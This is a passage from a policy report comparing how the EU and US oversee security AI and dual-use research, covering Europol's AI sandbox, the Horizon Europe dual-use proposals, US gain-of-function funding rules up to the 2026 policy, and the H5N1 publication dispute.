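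Statewatch also claimed that high-risk systems used by EU and national authorities had a "total exemption" from the Act until at least 2031. Pingen (2025) repeated the date in a law journal article, *Secretive Security AI Agenda Sparks Concern Over Civil Liberties*. The claim is too broad, because the delay covers only systems introduced before the high-risk rules start, and the Act's bans apply to public authorities in the meantime. The deadline for most systems that public authorities use is 2 August 2030. AI components of the EU's large migration and police databases have until 31 December 2030 if they were in place by August 2027, which may explain the later date.

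### Europol's sandbox

Europol planned a "sandbox", an isolated computer environment where its staff could develop and test AI. Its interests included voice print analysis and software that estimates a speaker's age and gender. According to documents from 2023 that Jones and Lanneau obtained, the sandbox would have one part without personal data and another where developers could test algorithms "against a live, operational dataset containing personal data".

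Testing on real police data can reveal faults that volunteers' recordings would not, such as trouble with poor phone lines. But Europol's files contain information about victims, witnesses and people who were wrongly suspected, none of whom agreed to its use in developing software. Statewatch warns that training on police data could reproduce existing discrimination. If officers stopped one ethnic group more often, for example, a model might learn to treat people from that group as more suspicious.

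Europol's sandbox differs from the AI Act's "regulatory sandboxes", which every member state must have in operation by 2 August 2027. In a regulatory sandbox, a developer agrees a plan with a regulator, which supervises the work. Europol would run its own sandbox, although the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how the agency handles personal data. If Europol built the voice tool there with its own money, REA's outside ethics experts would not review it, and REA would hold no deliverables for the public to request.

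### How the funding source changes the checks

The European Defence Fund has its own regulation, (EU) 2021/697. Its ethics procedure resembles the one for civil research, but its rules on results give national governments more control.

| | Civil security research under Horizon Europe | European Defence Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Civil applications only | Defence products and technologies |
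| Ethics review | Self-assessment, screening and, for serious cases, full assessment | Much the same, with independent experts supporting the Commission |
| Specific limits on weapons | Not needed, because the work must be civil | No weapons that international law prohibits, and no lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over strikes on people |
| Control of classified results | The Commission acts as originator | The participants' home countries decide who acts as originator |
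| Access to results | The public can read public deliverables | Governments can read a special report on each research project, under confidentiality rules |
| AI Act when the system is in use | Applies to police and border use | Does not apply to exclusively military use |

The limits on weapons do not cover surveillance, so a military camera system that tracks people across a city could pass them. The ethics experts could still object, but they review the project before the consortium has built the system, and the AI Act would not require a rights assessment when an army started using it.

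A defence ministry that is the originator of a document classified CONFIDENTIAL or above may also be able to block its release to the public. Governments have a reasonable argument for this, since the document may describe weaknesses in equipment that their soldiers use. But the same ministry may be the customer for the system it describes.

Neither EU procedure covers research that a national intelligence service funds on its own. Oversight of that research depends on national law, and the AI Act does not apply if the service uses the results only for national security.

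### Opening the research programme to dual-use work

The boundary between civil and military funding has already begun to change. According to SwissCore's *From dual use innovation to research security*, the Commission proposed a 2026 pilot in which the European Innovation Council (EIC), the part of Horizon Europe that supports start-ups, would fund dual-use projects. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026) reported that the EU opened a €100 million call in June 2026 to help defence companies grow.

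In July 2025, the Commission proposed that the next Horizon Europe, for 2028 to 2034, be allowed to fund dual-use work, meaning work with both civil and military uses. EU governments agreed a partial negotiating position on 26 June 2026, according to ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on partial position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034* (2026). The text, in the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), calls for "dual-use by design". Some calls for proposals would fund only dual-use technologies, and projects in open calls could also include dual-use work. The European Innovation Council would also support defence start-ups.

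Purely military research would have a separate programme under a new European Competitiveness Fund, and the Horizon Europe rules on participation and publication would not apply to it. The governments have not yet agreed on this part of the text or on the budget, which provisionally includes €6.4 billion for joint research on resilience, security, the defence industry and space. That is four times the present civil security budget, but it covers more subjects.

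Supporters of dual-use research can argue that separate civilian and military programmes waste money. A system that finds survivors under rubble could also find wounded soldiers, so the EU might pay for much of the same work twice. Opponents can object that civilian and military users need different checks. The AI Act would cover a voice tool from a dual-use project if the police used it, but not if only an army did. Reviewers would have to assess both uses before anyone knew who would buy the tool.

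The governments' text also changes the definition of "research security" to include both the transfer of critical technology to foreign armies and the use of knowledge to "suppress, infringe on or undermine" fundamental rights. This could give security reviewers a reason to consider misuse by governments, which currently does not clearly belong to either the ethics or the security appraisal. However, much of the surrounding text concerns threats from outside the EU, so reviewers might not apply the definition to a European police force. Applicants might also have to submit a security self-assessment and an initial risk management plan, but only "where appropriate".

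The European Parliament is behind schedule. Its industry and research committee was due to vote by 10 September and the full Parliament on 5 October, with negotiations from mid-October (Martel Innovate, *EU Council agrees negotiating position on next research framwork programme FP10*, 2026). The committee did not adopt its position until 10 November. It asked for €200 billion, compared with the Commission's €175 billion (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation*, 2026). On the same day, it voted 61 to 13 for a larger Competitiveness Fund, including new support for defence research (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back €30b budget increase*, 2026).

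In late November, Parliament was still debating the EU's overall budget for 2028 to 2034, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The programme is due to start on 1 January 2028, so negotiators need to agree its rules by about the summer of 2027. Negotiators could still change the dual-use provisions.

If those provisions remain, the public may find it harder to obtain results even where the Horizon Europe rules on openness apply. For a project with military uses, officials could more often refuse access on grounds of defence or public security, which no public interest can override, rather than on the commercial grounds REA used for iBorderCtrl.

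## How biology research is reviewed before and during funding

Biologists have argued for more than twenty years about what to do with useful research that could help someone cause great harm, a problem that the EU's reviewers of security AI also face. The US government has tried to solve it mainly through funding rules, issuing five sets since 2012. The latest, from July 2026, bars federal money for some experiments and sends doubtful ones to a single national review body.

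American officials gave the name "dual-use research of concern" (DURC) to life-sciences research whose results someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm. The most heated arguments are about "gain-of-function" research, which alters an infectious agent or toxin in ways that may make it more harmful, more contagious or able to infect new species. Scientists do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines and treatments, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Reviewers must consider accidents as well as misuse, because an altered virus that escapes from a laboratory could start an outbreak.

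### From the Fink report to the 2024 policy

In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they begin. The committee trusted scientists to do most of this review themselves, starting with the university biosafety committees that already checked genetic engineering. It also proposed a national advisory board, which the government soon created. Rules for funders came only in 2012, during a dispute over whether journals should publish two bird flu studies.

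| Year | Rules | Scope | Who reviews the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | DURC policy for federal agencies | Seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed agents and toxins | The agency that funds it |
| 2014 | DURC policy for research institutions | The same | A committee at the university or institute, which reports to the agency |
| 2017 | Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens | Work likely to create or use pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | A panel in the funding department, before the award |
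| 2024 | Combined policy | Category 1: DURC with a longer list of agents. Category 2: pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | The institution and the agency, plus the department for Category 2 |
| 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | Any biological agent | The institution, the agency and a new national body |

Under the policies of 2012 and 2014, a researcher could look up whether an agent was on the list. If it was not, the DURC rules did not apply, however risky the experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, gave its grant holders until September 2015 to set up a standing "institutional review entity" (IRE) to identify and assess DURC. Many American universities have therefore had such a committee for over ten years.

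The 2017 guidance ended a three-year pause in federal funding for certain studies of influenza and coronaviruses. For the most worrying projects, it moved the review from the agency to its parent department, which for NIH is the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It defined those projects by what the pathogen could do rather than by a fixed list.

The 2024 policy combined the two approaches. NIH told researchers to assess their work when writing a proposal and throughout the project, and advised institutions to start training staff. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that research on extinct pathogens would receive the highest levels of scrutiny and that the new rules put more emphasis on risks to plants and animals. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus and called it "a lot clearer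 and more specific in many ways" than its predecessor.

Rules that change this often are expensive to follow, but there is a case for revising them. Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, told a Senate committee that policy seldom moves as fast as science, so oversight needs flexible instruments. The government can rewrite a funding policy much faster than Congress can amend a law, though a new administration can discard the policy just as fast.

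### The order of May 2025 and the suspended projects

The 2024 policy took effect on 6 May 2025. One day earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14292, which made it almost certain that the policy would be replaced. According to *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, the University of Minnesota's guidance page for its researchers, the order paused research that could make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous to Americans. It also gave officials 120 days to develop a new policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

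Experts disagreed about the order from the start. Several told the journal *Science* that the order was vague and too broad and could curtail low-risk studies with high potential benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order because he had long warned that the research it targeted could cause a pandemic.

In June 2025, NIH announced that under the order it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function projects run by foreign organizations in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend all other such projects at least until the new policy was in place. It would accept no requests for exceptions.

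NIH suspended funding for 40 projects the following month. The magazine Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research attacked the list because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. About half of the projects involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*. Others examined the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

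The suspensions are the best available evidence of what can happen when officials apply a broad definition in a hurry. They are weaker evidence about the 2026 policy, because it creates an expert panel to hear scientists' cases, which those affected in 2025 did not have. However, the new policy keeps much of the order's wording.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research and replaces all four earlier sets of rules. The White House dated the policy 20 July, and HHS announced it on 28 July in a press release, *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research* (2026).

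A project counts as DGOF if it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, weakening the effect of immunity or vaccines, creating resistance to treatment, and bringing back an extinct agent. The ban also covers "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

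The government describes this as a move from a list of agents to an assessment of risk. A "biological agent" now means almost any microorganism or infectious material that can harm people, animals, plants, the food supply or equipment, so a mould that spoils grain could qualify.

Research that might produce one of the seven outcomes, but is less likely to, is "potential DGOF". An agency may fund it after the new national body has reviewed it. The government tries to set a lower limit for this category by excluding outcomes that experts would consider technically possible but highly unlikely. It does not define "substantial risk", which marks the upper limit, although the phrase can determine whether a project goes to review or becomes ineligible for federal funding.

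A team developing a tuberculosis drug might need to know how easily the bacterium could become resistant to it. Resistance is one of the seven outcomes, so the decision depends on how likely that result is and on its consequences for society. Two reviewers could apply the definition correctly and still disagree. One could point out that the disease spreads slowly and that doctors have other drugs, and the other could reply that resistant tuberculosis already kills many people.

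The policy is also unclear about how much a project's benefits count. According to its opening paragraph, some research should not take place "in any circumstance", because its benefits do not outweigh its risks. But the government tells reviewers in a footnote to the definition to weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. Officials could therefore justify either a strict or a lenient decision.

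#### Computer models

The ban mostly does not cover purely computational research, even if scientists use software to design new forms of biological agents. It applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent based on such a design. It also applies to computational work that involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern.

The White House policy alludes to the risks of AI but does not call for a ban on its use in hazardous biology projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

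The line is practical because biologists use computer models for nearly everything, and a design on a screen cannot infect anyone. But a dangerous design can leave the laboratory as a file, and someone who isn't applying for an American grant may build the agent. The government recognises this kind of danger elsewhere in the policy by counting an "information hazard" among the possible negative consequences of research.

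#### Research abroad and private money

Agencies may not fund life-sciences research in countries of concern, or research in other foreign countries by institutions or individuals of concern. Before funding other work abroad that could pose a threat, they must assess whether the institution can provide adequate oversight.

The federal government has less control over privately funded research. A university that receives federal life-sciences money must look for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and potential DGOF research in its privately funded work and report it once a year. The policy strongly encourages the university to prevent and stop such research, but banning it would require a new law. A company with no federal grants does not have to report anything, although ignoring the policy could count against it if it later applies for federal money.

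### From the researcher's attestation to the award

A research proposal passes through up to five steps:

1. The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, decides whether it meets either definition and attests to this in writing. If it may do so, the investigator and the institution's review entity complete an initial analysis of risks and benefits before they submit the proposal.
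2. The institution certifies that the proposal is accurate and that the investigator has attested correctly. A designated official, the institutional contact for DGOF, signs for it.
3. The funding agency checks the attestations of all proposals it is considering for funding and looks for risky projects that the applicants missed. If a project is potential DGOF, the agency asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
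4. The independent third-party review body (ITPRB), one panel for the whole US government, examines these documents and makes a recommendation. It should do so within 90 days "to the extent practicable".
5. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the investigator and the institution must accept the risk plan as a condition of the money.

FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies, describes the attestation more narrowly, as an affirmation by investigators and institutions that the research is not DGOF. This will be a short formality for most applicants, who study nothing dangerous, but a few will be making a judgement about their own work that determines whether it enters the oversight system.

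#### The institution's committee

The review entity needs at least five members who know enough biology to judge the research. Members cannot review projects in which they have a conflict of interest, and they may have to sign non-disclosure agreements before they see sensitive material. The government encourages universities to add local residents and members of the biosafety committee.

A committee based at the institution can visit the laboratory and talk to its staff. However, the institution appoints the committee's members and would receive the grant, and the rules do not require any members from outside. At a small university, a biologist may review the work of a colleague who will later review theirs.

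#### The national review body

According to Huxiu, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer review the research they fund. The new body separates reviewers from funders more than the 2012 policy did, under which each agency reviewed its own projects. The change from the 2017 system is smaller, because a panel in NIH's parent department already reviewed the most worrying proposals.

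The funding agencies and other departments set up the ITPRB, and officials can sit on it alongside outside experts. It must disclose its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Their expertise must range from molecular biology and clinical medicine to cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. Intelligence and defence agencies will be able to share information with the panel, so it could learn of threats that a university committee would not hear about.

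The ITPRB makes a "final recommendation", but the funding agency makes the decision. The government does not explain in the policy what happens if an agency wants to fund a project against the panel's advice. Some members of Congress wanted a stronger body, and two bills from March 2025 would have created an independent board to "review and approve" federal funding for high-risk life-sciences research, according to GAO, the auditor that works for Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists independent federal review and an outright ban on funding as options for legislators. The White House has combined versions of both without a new law.

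An agency head can ask for a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days, if the likely benefits exceed the risks. The research must also either respond directly to a declared health or agricultural emergency or be critical to national security.

#### The risk plan

The plan must describe changes to the experiments that will keep them from becoming DGOF. It must also include safeguards such as cybersecurity, limits on laboratory access, and controls on how the team shares information.

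The government allows agencies to fund potential DGOF research after review, but it specifies that this plan is "not a plan on how to allow" either DGOF or potential DGOF. Taken literally, that wording would require investigators to redesign a project until it was no longer potential DGOF, and then it would not have needed the review. The wording more likely means that they must reduce the risk as far as they can instead of merely containing it. Agencies will have to settle this in their guidance, because investigators need to know when a plan is good enough.

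### Checks during the project

At least once a year, the institution's committee re-evaluates every project that went through the ITPRB. It checks whether the team is following the plan and whether the safeguards still suit the work. The agency must approve any changes to the safeguards. Investigators whose projects did not go to the ITPRB must keep assessing the work themselves and tell the agency if the aims, key staff or partner institutions change.

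If a new risk emerges, the investigator's duties depend on how serious it is and whether the ITPRB has already reviewed the project:

| What the investigator finds | What the investigator must do |
|---|---|
| The research may be potential DGOF, and the ITPRB has not reviewed it | Halt it, analyse the risks and benefits with the committee, and inform the agency; no fixed time limit |
| The ITPRB has reviewed the research, but its potential DGOF risk has since increased | Halt it and notify the committee, the institutional contact and the agency, to determine whether the risk plan needs changes or the project needs another review; no fixed time limit |
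| The research may be DGOF, whether or not the ITPRB has reviewed it | Halt it immediately and notify the committee, the institutional contact and the agency within 24 hours |

The 24-hour reporting rule exists because nobody can fully predict an experiment. It relies on the investigator, who has the most to lose and may forfeit years of work by reporting.

#### Audits of negative answers

The government has a partial safeguard against investigators who wrongly declare that their research is harmless. Each year, the ITPRB may audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of these declarations, called "negative attestations." A scientist who made one false declaration a year for four years would have about a 32 percent chance (0.75⁴) of never being audited, even if the panel audited the full 25 percent every year.

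The panel does not have to audit a quarter of negative attestations, or any of them. If agencies received 20,000 in a year, auditing a quarter would mean opening 5,000 files, or about 20 every working day. The same experts must also review proposals within 90 days, and are unlikely to manage both without a large staff. A much smaller sample could still deter deliberate lies, but it would find few honest mistakes.

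#### Penalties

An investigator or institution that breaks the rules may lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. The government can treat a violation by one scientist as a violation by the employer. Five years without such grants would severely damage a large research university, so its managers have a strong reason to watch their own laboratories.

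Recipients must also agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That term comes from the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue for three times its losses if someone knowingly obtains federal money through a false statement. Whistleblowers can also bring such cases and receive a share of what the government recovers. A junior researcher who knows that an attestation is false can therefore take legal action without relying on the university or the funder.

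The penalties apply to a failure to "recognize and report" unanticipated DGOF research, and the word "recognize" makes their scope much broader. A scientist who hides a dangerous result deserves punishment, but one who honestly misjudges an ambiguous result could face the same five-year penalty. Agencies "may" impose these penalties, so they can be lenient, but applicants cannot count on leniency when they decide what to study.

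### Progress by December 2026

News reports of the deadlines differ by about a week because some count from the date on the policy and others from its public release.

| Task | Time allowed | Counting from 20 July | Counting from 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the ITPRB | 90 days | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Issue agency guidance to institutions and list foreign entities of concern | 120 days | 17 November 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
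| Set up institutional committees, start training and change grant terms | 180 days | 16 January 2027 | 24 January 2027 |

The policy's introduction gives agencies 180 days to issue the guidance, but a later section gives them 120. The longer period may be for each agency's internal procedures and the shorter one for instructions to universities, but the government does not make this distinction clearly. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, uses 120 days.

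Scientists whose projects NIH suspended must wait until agencies have issued guidance and the review mechanisms exist. Officials can then process the projects under the new rules, though some will still face up to 90 days of review.

Both earlier deadlines had passed by December 2026, but it is unclear whether the agencies met them. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the flagged projects as paused until NIH set its own requirements. The 40 projects from 2025 were among them, and NIH had since paused at least several more, according to Huxiu.

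Universities are preparing for a second change at the same time. In August, NIH (2026) published a draft biosafety policy that would extend its laboratory rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk research. The consultation closed on 19 October. The draft is mainly meant to prevent accidents, but many university staff will have to carry out both changes.

### Scientists' objections and the government's replies

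The most common complaint is that researchers cannot tell what the policy forbids. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch, who wants stricter controls, as saying that the policy's possible implementations "range from too permissive to too restrictive". This criticism is more serious than a complaint that the rules are too strict, because an agency that read "substantial risk" as near certainty would ban almost nothing, while one that followed NIH's 2025 example could stop ordinary work on tuberculosis.

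Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, went further and told Reardon that she thought the policy was intended to "put a chill" on all infectious disease research. The policy's text does not support so strong a claim about motive, since it leaves most such research eligible for funding. In the account that Huxiu translated, she also argues that researchers often cannot predict the result of an experiment, which is why they do it. That argument is harder to answer. The government requires researchers to halt work and report surprises. But as long as it can also punish them for failing to recognise a dangerous result, cautious scientists may choose safer subjects or declare far too many projects, which would slow the national panel for everyone.

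The American Society for Microbiology objected, in a statement quoted by CIDRAP, that shutting down the broad categories of research in the policy would impede the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that he welcomed the attempt to hold other countries to American standards, but said the government should invest in safe facilities and training at home instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness.

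The government's reply is in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a web page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. ASPR says the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research or its publication, does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, and will streamline oversight. Officials can also cite the 30-day review for emergencies.

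This only partly answers Segal. The emergency route is available only after officials declare an emergency, but laboratories do preparedness work years earlier, when nobody knows which disease will spread. Some of that work might qualify as critical to national security if an agency head requests it. The promise to streamline is easier to defend. One panel and one set of definitions could be simpler than two categories, several lists of agents and a separate review in each department, provided the agencies interpret the definitions the same way.

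Other critics doubt that the country needs another panel. An expert told Infection Control Today (2026) that existing safeguards already support safe science, and asked what gap the new panel fills and who chooses its members. The gap is fairly clear, because under the earlier rules no single body compared projects across agencies or checked a sample of the researchers who reported no risk. The choice of members is less reassuring, because the agencies that fund the research also establish the panel.

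The government believes the older approach failed because it managed dangerous research without ever forbidding it. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a statement by its director, stresses that the policy is the first explicit government-wide prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. People who believe a single accident could kill millions will accept the loss of many useful studies to prevent it, while those who think natural outbreaks are the greater danger will see that loss as the main drawback. Better definitions would help both sides but would not settle which danger is greater.

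### Germany, Canada and the WHO

In 2014, the DFG, Germany's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, recommended that research institutions set up ethics committees for "security-relevant research". Many universities and institutes have done so, though no federal law requires it. The German Ethics Council proposed a national commission established by law that same year, but it was never created.

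A German scientist who worries that a project could do harm can ask the local committee for an opinion. The committee may suggest a safer design, a different partner or more care over publication, but the scientist remains responsible for the decision. These committees can consider work from any funder and in any discipline, so an engineer working on face recognition can consult the same people as a virologist. Researchers may speak more frankly to a committee that cannot take away their funding, but those who see no problem, or prefer not to look for one, may never consult it.

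Canada regulates laboratories rather than grants. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, anyone who works with human pathogens above the lowest risk level generally needs a federal licence. Research institutions that apply for one must explain how they will oversee safety, security and dual-use risks. These rules also apply to privately funded work, which the American policy mostly leaves to voluntary action.

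The World Health Organization (WHO) published a global framework for the responsible use of the life sciences in 2022. It addresses laboratory accidents, theft of dangerous materials and misuse of research together, though many countries handle them separately, and suggests what governments, funders, institutions, publishers and scientists can do about them. In *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022) took the framework as a reminder that many countries still lacked awareness of the problem and the structures to govern it. The WHO cannot inspect a laboratory or withhold a grant, so its advice takes effect only where a government, funder or institution adopts it.

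## What biology oversight publishes and what it withholds

American biologists can usually publish the results of federally funded work, even if officials hesitated before funding it. The funding rules mainly determine which experiments take place, and an older, simpler rule governs what happens to the results.

### Classified or open

President Reagan set that rule in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Officials feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring military technology through American universities. A 1982 study by the National Academy of Sciences had found that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities and open publication.

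Under the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must classify the information. It must consider classification before awarding a grant and review its grants periodically afterwards. It may not otherwise restrict how scientists conduct or report federally funded fundamental research unless a statute allows it.

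"Fundamental research" means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The term excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. A university study of how accents affect voice recognition would qualify, but a company's prototype for a police force probably would not.

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's "sensitive" label for research of this kind. A Horizon Europe funder can restrict an unclassified university report through the grant agreement. An American agency would have to classify the report, which means vetting staff, securing premises and excluding most foreign researchers. Few agencies will do this for a university project, and the executive order on classification forbids classifying basic research that has no clear connection to national security.

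The American system has some middle ground between classified and public information. Agencies can label their own records "controlled unclassified information", and export-control statutes can restrict unclassified technical data. An early commentary, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole that could let the administration reassert control.

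Defence agencies also departed from the rule after the attacks of September 2001. Universities and companies complained of new restrictions on unclassified research, and in June 2008 the Pentagon's head of acquisition, John Young, ordered the agencies not to impose them on fundamental research. The Federation of American Scientists described his memorandum in *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. The memorandum restated a presidential directive from 1985, which suggests that not everyone had been following it.

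Officials must decide early whether research will be classified or open, which is the weakness of relying on that choice. If an unclassified project produces alarming results, they have few good options left, as they discovered in 2011.

### The bird-flu papers

In 2011, two teams submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam wrote for *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wrote for *Nature*. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. NIH helped pay for both studies and classified neither.

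The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert board that officials created after the Fink report, to read the papers. In December 2011, the government announced the board's advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had never made such a request before.

The board could only request this, because its role is advisory and the government had not classified the research. The journals held the papers back voluntarily. *Science* agreed to cooperate only if there was a written plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them to protect public health.

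Nobody produced a workable plan for sharing the withheld details with selected recipients. Officials would have had to decide who qualified, in dozens of countries, and how to stop recipients from passing the details on. Laboratories in countries with outbreaks had a strong claim because they had supplied virus samples and needed to know which changes to watch for. American export law was another obstacle. It largely exempts published research, so withholding the details and sending them to selected foreigners could have brought them under licensing rules.

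The World Health Organization gathered 22 people in Geneva in February 2012, including both lead researchers and representatives of the journals. The group concluded that no system for sharing the full papers only with selected readers could be ready in time, and preferred publishing both papers in full after a delay. Several members had an interest in that outcome, but they were right that no such system existed.

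The advisory board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's, and by 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would give less immediate help to an attacker than the board had feared, and would help health officials monitor the virus.

On the first day of the meeting, the government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern. Aftergood (2012) explained in *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* that officials could now classify a project or end its funding if milder measures were inadequate. Having this procedure for future projects made it easier for them to allow publication of these two papers. *Nature* published one in May, and *Science* published the other in June.

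Michael Osterholm, one of the six members who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH in a letter that later leaked. He wrote that the agenda favoured publication and that the classified briefing was incomplete. He was on the losing side, so his account warrants some caution. But his complaint applies to any body of cleared reviewers, because they can judge only what officials show them.

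The board's original compromise was sensible in principle, because a reader who wants to know whether a virus could become more dangerous doesn't need a laboratory protocol. It failed because officials tried to draw up a list of trusted readers after the research was finished, while two journals were waiting and the press was watching.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to *Science* counted as exporting sensitive technology and required a licence under the EU's export rules on dual-use goods. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. Erasmus MC then challenged the requirement in court.

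The EU rules exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013, a court in Haarlem held that neither exemption applied, because the work had a practical aim and the team had gone beyond what others had published. An appeal court in Amsterdam set that judgment aside in July 2015, but on procedural grounds. Erasmus MC already had its licence, so the judges held that it no longer had enough at stake to bring the case.

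Three years of litigation therefore left open the main question of whether a European scientist with a similar manuscript needed the government's permission to publish it. The American directive favoured publishing the same work, but the Dutch government could have kept it from readers everywhere by refusing permission, even if no one had classified any of it.

### Reviewers whom the public could not name

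After the dispute, American officials put more effort into reviewing proposals before funding them. Under the 2017 framework, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) examined the most worrying ones. The panel met in secret, and only the advisory board and a few members of Congress knew its members, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for disclosure.

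ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, records in *Research Reviews* that the panel reviewed four projects in all. Two of them predated the framework, having passed scientific review in 2013 before the funding pause of October 2014 interrupted them, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*. Only two other projects reached the panel before the government replaced the framework.

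The panel had received three referrals by January 2023, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The panel's recommendations did not bind the agency that would fund the work.

The public first learned of the panel's approvals in February 2019, when *Science* reported that HHS had cleared further bird-flu research by Fouchier and Kawaoka the year before without announcing it. HHS would not release the reviews because, it said, they contained proprietary information and details of a grant competition. Critics replied that nobody could assess the decision without knowing the reasons for it.

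The panel reviewed only four NIH proposals in several years, perhaps because very few were dangerous enough to need it, or perhaps because NIH staff referred too few. Publishing the four reviews in full would not have shown which explanation is right, because the evidence was in the files of projects that NIH never referred.

The government had noticed the problem of trust by January 2020, when it asked the advisory board how to balance security with public transparency (NSABB, 2022). The board was more open than the panel it examined. It heard from the public before deciding on its draft findings, according to the minutes of its January meeting, and NSABB (2023) also noted the members' conflict-of-interest rules.

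NSABB (2023) found that the secret panel appeared to have the right expertise. Confidentiality protected personal and proprietary information and helped members speak openly. But the board concluded that the public would not trust the process without more transparency.

Congress's auditors at GAO also found it unclear how HHS reviewed and approved proposals, in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). They recommended that the department share non-sensitive information about the process, including who took part and what expertise they had, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. They also wanted a consistent standard for "reasonably anticipated", the phrase that determined which proposals went to the panel.

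In 2026, GAO was still asking HHS to publish key information about its risk reviews, this time including the steps taken to reduce risk. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the request.

It is reasonable to keep reviewers anonymous, because gain-of-function research attracts furious public argument and some experts would refuse to serve if strangers could look up their names. However, the field is small, so a reviewer may have trained with an applicant or competed with them for grants, and outsiders can't spot such a conflict on an anonymous panel. HHS could have published each member's expertise and type of employer without a name. The public could then have seen whether the panel included anyone from outside government, but not whether a member was too close to an applicant.

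### What the 2026 policy makes public

Under the policy of July 2026, the new national review body, the ITPRB, must report publicly each year on its recommendations to funding agencies. It must also provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. This answers the main complaint about the old panel, although the U.S. Government does not specify that the names must be made public. They probably must be, because the requirement appears under a heading that includes the word "transparency".

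| Information | Framework of 2017 | Policy of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' names | Not public | The body must provide them, without a stated audience |
| Recommendations | A short official account of four projects | A public report every year, with exceptions |
| Reasons for each recommendation | Not public | No duty to publish |
| Final funding decisions | No routine announcement | No specific duty to publish |
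| Projects whose investigators reported no risk | Not public | Not public, but the body may audit a sample |

The yearly report must leave out anything that "might compromise" national security, the safety and security of research, confidential business information, identifiable sensitive information about individuals, or legitimate intellectual property interests. This is a low threshold, because the American panel can omit a passage if harm is merely possible, while EU access law normally requires more than a hypothetical risk. The policy has no procedure for challenging an omission.

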